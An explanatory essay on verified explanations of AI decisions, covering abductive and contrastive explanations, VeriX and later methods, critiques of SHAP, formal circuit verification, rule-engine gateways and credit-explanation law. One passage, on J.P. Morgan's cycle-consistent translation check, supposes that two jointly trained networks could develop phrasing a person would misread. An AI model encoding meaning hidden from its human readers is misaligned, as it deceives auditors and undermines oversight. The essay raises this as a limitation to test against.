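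A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the output if they changed and all the others stayed the same. Here the only one is income and debt together, which could add 120 points. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) explain that every contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every abductive one. Otherwise the output could change while all the features of an abductive explanation stayed fixed, which is impossible by definition. A program that has found all the explanations of one kind can therefore work out all those of the other.

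An applicant who hears only that their income decided the outcome might find a job that pays $100,000, apply again with the same debt, and be refused again. The contrastive explanation shows that both income and debt have to change, but not by how much. A verifier might give the example of an applicant with an income of $100,000 and no debt, although an income of $68,000 and a debt of $10,000 would have been enough for approval.

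Neither kind of explanation shows why the model gives debt so much weight, or whether people with such debts fail to repay their loans.

### The deletion algorithm

The usual way to find an abductive explanation is to start with all the features and remove the unnecessary ones:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any permitted value, together with any features freed earlier.
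3. Ask a verifier whether the output can now change.
4. If it can't, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation.
5. Continue until every feature has had its turn.

In the loan example, suppose the algorithm begins with income. Freeing it could add 60 points, which is less than 78, so income stays free. Freeing debt as well could add 120 points, so the algorithm keeps debt fixed. Freeing age alongside income could add only 68, so age stays free and the explanation is debt. If the algorithm had begun with debt, the explanation would have been income.

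The algorithm can't test each feature separately and then free all those that pass. In the example, income and debt would each pass, but freeing both can change the decision.

If the verifier returns "unknown", the algorithm keeps the feature, so a short deadline can make an explanation larger than necessary but can't make it false.

The algorithm needs one query per feature, so three for the loan. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so its explanation takes 13 minutes at one second per query. The explanation is minimal, meaning that no feature can be removed from it, but there may be a smaller one made up of different features. Finding the smallest can take exponentially many queries.

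### Explaining an image pixel by pixel

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the deletion algorithm to image classifiers, using the verifier Marabou. On average, explanations for handwritten digits contained 181 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. For traffic signs, the averages were 357 pixels and 854 seconds.

VeriX lets the free pixels change only slightly, by up to 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs. This makes the queries easier but the explanations weaker, because a larger change to a free pixel might still change the label. If the network is locally robust at the chosen distance, no pixel has to stay fixed, so the explanation is empty. The loan explanation would also be empty if each figure could change by only 5%, because no such change would add close to 78 points.

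VeriX first tests the pixels that affect the network's score least, which keeps its explanations much smaller. When Wu and colleagues used a random order instead, the average explanation of a digit grew from 181 pixels to 294. An incomplete verifier cut the time from 175 seconds to 106, but the explanations grew to 331 pixels.

Some of VeriX's explanations show that the network relies on the absence of strokes as well as their presence. A person asked why a picture shows a 2 would point to the white strokes. VeriX also includes black pixels from the background, because white pixels there could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3.

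The researchers compared VeriX with Anchors, a popular tool that uses sampling to look for a nearly sufficient set of features. Anchors took only 13 seconds per digit, but its explanations were much larger, at 495 pixels. When the researchers replaced the rest of each image with parts of 1,000 other images, only 37 of Anchors' 100 explanations for digits and 15 of its 100 for signs held up. They list VeriX's explanations as 100% robust, but only to changes of a few per cent, which is a much easier test than a new background.

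In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) measured how many of Anchors' explanations were sufficient in the formal sense. The share was 25% for digits, 3% for small photographs and 17% for traffic signs. Most explanations therefore left out something that could have changed the label.

### Faster and more compact explanations

Later methods save time by checking many pixels with one query or by making each query easier. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, which frees half of the remaining pixels at once. If the label can't change, one query has settled all of them; otherwise, VeriX+ splits that half and tries again. It also uses bound propagation to choose a better order for checking pixels, which makes the explanations smaller.

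The 2025 method by Bassan and colleagues merges neurons that behave similarly and queries the resulting smaller network. It merges them so that any explanation sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a query fails only because the smaller network is too imprecise, the method splits some merged neurons again. The final explanation is the same one the deletion algorithm finds.

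*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) goes further and frees many pixels without checking each one separately. (It is unrelated to the pedestrian monitor of the same name.) It uses bound propagation to calculate the most that each pixel could contribute to changing the label, much like the last column of the loan table. It then frees as many pixels as it can while their total contribution stays too small to change the label.

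| Method | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ | Digits, convolutional | 106 pixels, 439 s | 101 pixels, 42 s |
| VeriX+ | Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 pixels, 1,898 s | 356 pixels, 251 s |
| Merged neurons | Digits | 208 s | 122 s |
| Merged neurons | Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |
| FAME | Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s |
| FAME | Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s |

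The baseline for VeriX+ is the original VeriX, for merged neurons it is the plain deletion algorithm, and for FAME it is VeriX+. The papers used different networks and hardware, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

FAME doesn't guarantee a minimal explanation, because its bounds overestimate how much changing the pixels can affect the network's output. On the last network in the table, its explanations were larger than those of VeriX+. On the other sign network they were smaller, which is possible because the minimal explanation that VeriX+ finds isn't necessarily the smallest. Even 7.4 seconds is far too long to compute an explanation in a moving car.

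A bank has more time, since most applicants could wait five minutes for an explanation, and it can choose a model that is easier to explain. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models that add up a separate score for each feature, as in the loan example, but calculate each score with a small neural network. A verifier works out how far each feature could move the total, and the method sorts the features by that amount. It can then find the smallest possible explanation with only a few more queries to the verifier. The explanations averaged 3.8 features in 133 seconds on one credit data set and 5.6 features in 318 seconds on another.

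Sampling was much quicker on the same data, at 5 to 7 seconds, and gave shorter explanations, but a verifier confirmed that only 31% and 25% of them were sufficient. For still simpler models, which add up weighted features and can decline to decide, *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) reports provably smallest explanations with low and stable running times.

An applicant can read a list of four features, but a list of 322 pixels means little to anyone. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) therefore replaces pixels with concepts that people have words for. The explanation then depends on how well a program can erase a concept from the network's representation of an image, which is harder to define than holding a pixel's value fixed. Wu and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether people find verified explanations useful.

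The size of an explanation can help detect wrong labels, even if no one reads the explanation. For one digit network, explanations contained 177 pixels on average when the label was right and 399 when it was wrong. A simple program using the explanation's size and the network's confidence could tell right labels from wrong ones with 82% accuracy for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing. An unusually large explanation could therefore serve as a warning, but only for decisions that can wait about half a minute or longer.

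### The case against Shapley values

SHAP, the best-known tool for explaining AI decisions, gives each feature a score instead of selecting a set of features. The scores are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members. When the features are revealed one at a time, each one changes the model's expected output by some amount. A feature's score is the average of that change over all possible orders.

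Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues have argued since 2023 that these scores can be badly misleading. One of their examples, in the paper by Létoffé and colleagues, uses a model with only two features, so it is small enough to work through by hand. The decision to explain is the first row.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

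When feature 1 is 1, the output is always 1, so feature 1 alone is the abductive explanation and feature 2 is irrelevant. SHAP's calculation goes as follows:

1. Before anything is revealed, the expected output is the average of all four rows, 0.75.
2. If feature 1 comes first, the expected output rises to 1, a change of +0.25. Feature 2 then changes nothing.
3. If feature 2 comes first, the expected output rises to 1.25, a change of +0.5. Feature 1 then lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25.
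4. Feature 1 scores the average of +0.25 and −0.25, which is 0. Feature 2 scores the average of +0.5 and 0, which is 0.25.

SHAP can give all the credit to an irrelevant feature and none to the feature that determines the output. Marques-Silva and his colleagues have found similar cases among smooth models with continuous outputs. SHAP is widely used, and the paper that introduced it had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most important conclusions that rely on SHAP.

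The example proves that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. It also depends on what "important" means. Many users read SHAP scores as a list of what settled the decision, but a defender of SHAP could reply that nobody should read them that way, and that the scores correctly divide up the difference between this output and the average one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already argued that the scores don't match what people expect from an explanation.

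*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the fault to the expected output rather than to Shapley values themselves. The corrected version replaces the expected output with a test that gives 1 if the revealed features are sufficient to fix the output and 0 otherwise. In the example, feature 1 now scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. For the refused loan, income and debt would score 0.5 each and age would score 0.

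Exact scores take a lot of computation, because the number of sets of features doubles with every feature and passes a million at 20. The corrected tool, nuSHAP, therefore estimates them. Létoffé and colleagues compared it with SHAP on 11 data sets, measuring how similar the two tools' rankings were on a scale from 0 to 1. Average similarity ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a well-known data set of iris flowers. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is consistent with the result for digits but not with the one for irises. nuSHAP took 49 seconds per digit, while SHAP took 281. On the other data sets, nuSHAP took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds.

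For complex models, nuSHAP uses only a sample of inputs to test whether features are sufficient. Its scores are then not exact for the model or for all possible inputs, and an input missing from the sample could change them.

### Finding the part of a network that produced the output

All these methods treat the model as a black box and identify which inputs mattered. Mechanistic interpretability comes closer to explaining why the model produced its output, because it looks inside the network for a circuit, a small group of components that accounts for a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by running it on sample inputs while holding the rest of the network at fixed values, so the circuit might behave differently on inputs they didn't try.

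Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to close this gap. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, give both the same input, and have the verifier prove that their outputs differ by no more than a set amount for every input in a region. A similar setup proves that the circuit still works when the rest of the network takes any values that inputs in the region could produce. In their tests on small image networks, tiny changes to the input broke circuits found by sampling.

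They also want the circuit to be small, and one of their examples shows that "small" can have several meanings. In this example, a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines its six components with XOR, which makes two equal terms cancel out.

- Component 1 computes x₂.
- Components 2 and 3 each compute x₁.
- Components 4 and 5 each compute x₁ XOR x₂.
- Component 6 is always 0.

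Everything cancels except x₂, which is the output. Components 1, 2 and 3 form a circuit that breaks if any one of them is removed, but if both 2 and 3 are removed, component 1 works alone. Components 2 and 4 form another circuit. No smaller part of it works, but it is twice the size of component 1.

Stronger guarantees of minimality need more queries. For a network with 1,000 components, the weakest kind takes around ten queries, while a circuit from which no single component can be removed may take on the order of a million.

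In the example, component 1 alone and components 2 and 4 together each reproduce the output perfectly, so the proof doesn't show which of them is the reason for it. Even when there is only one circuit, somebody still has to work out what its components represent, because being told that "these 40 neurons are enough to produce the refusal" would not help the applicant.

### What a rule engine can explain

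A rule engine can give a clear reason when it blocks a decision. If a lending model proposes a loan to someone whose debt payments take up half of their income, and a rule requires less than 43%, the engine can report the rule and both figures. It should check all the rules before it responds, because an applicant who is told about only one problem may fix it and then be rejected for another.

A proof explains much less when the model itself proposes to refuse an application. Usually no rule forbids a refusal, so the gateway lets it through and records that it complied with the rules. That record is correct, but it doesn't tell the applicant why the model proposed to refuse. Rule checks can therefore explain the decisions they block but few others, and vendors who say these checks make AI decisions explainable are claiming too much.

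Rashie claims that the Lean-Agent Protocol, which checks an agent's actions against formal rules, satisfies legal requirements to explain credit decisions. When a proof fails, Lean produces a technical error message. The protocol is meant to find the rule that caused the failure, such as the 43% limit, and pass it to a second AI model, which writes a notice in ordinary language. Rashie calls this a one-to-one translation that can't contain an invented reason.

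The design does not guarantee that the explanation given to the applicant is accurate. The proof checker confirms only the formal statement, and the second model can make mistakes when it translates that statement into plain language. The first AI translation, from the bank's policy into Lean, may also be wrong. If it turned a limit of 43% into 34%, even a perfect second translation would accurately explain a rule the bank never adopted. For a simple limit, using a fixed sentence with blanks for the two figures would avoid the risk of error in the second translation.

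### Checking a plain-language explanation of a proof

Certificates can be much more complicated than one failed limit, and fixed sentences are then harder to write. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, try to check the translation. They work at J.P. Morgan, and their certificates describe financial compliance processes, for example by listing the steps through which a process can reach a forbidden state. Their system works as follows:

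1. One small neural network turns the certificate into English, copying the names of states directly from it.
2. A second network reads only the English text and reconstructs the certificate.
3. An ordinary program compares the two certificates. If the reconstruction contains a fact that the original lacks, the explanation fails.

Of 420 test explanations, 90.0% passed. The best pair of large language models, given a few examples, reached 76.1%. The small networks took about 185 milliseconds per certificate, which is fast enough for many software agents. Because the check needs no human, a bank could hold back the one explanation in ten that fails.

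An explanation that passes the check may still be incomplete or misleading. The check detects false additions but not omissions, so a text that mentions two of ten steps can pass. The researchers measure omissions separately, since a reader may prefer a shorter text. The two networks also learned together, so they could in principle develop a phrase that the second one decodes correctly but a person would misunderstand. Training on model explanations makes this less likely, but only a test with human readers could rule it out.

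Even a perfect translation explains only the certificate. An auditor can use the translation to learn why a process can never skip an approval step, but not why the model approved a particular customer.

### What lenders have to explain by law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give people who are refused credit the right to know the specific main reasons. According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the lender may not leave out a main one. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason such as "length of residence" is enough.

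This is less than a full explanation, but a formal explanation could fall short of it. For the refused loan, "income" is a correct abductive explanation, but a notice that gave only that reason would omit debt, which mattered just as much. To find both reasons formally, the lender would have to look at all the abductive explanations or use the contrastive one. But the lender doesn't need a proof, because the commentary accepts simpler methods, such as picking the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of other applicants.

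Rashie refers to guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that lenders can't use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse for not giving reasons. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, including 67 documents in May 2025. Lenders must still give reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require it.

European law requires something closer to a contrastive explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in this position can demand a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, so a machine-checked proof on its own presumably wouldn't either. The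 court suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. "With an income of $68,000 and a debt of $10,000, you would have got the loan" is an explanation of that kind, and a verifier can confirm that it is true of the model.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect people and are based on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 in some cases and August 2028 in others. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from most of those duties, so it is unclear whether people can already rely on it. Once they can, the organisation using the system will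 have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A gateway's log could help explain the system's role by showing that the model proposed the refusal and that no person reviewed it. To explain the main elements of the decision, the bank would still need to know which facts about the applicant determined the outcome.
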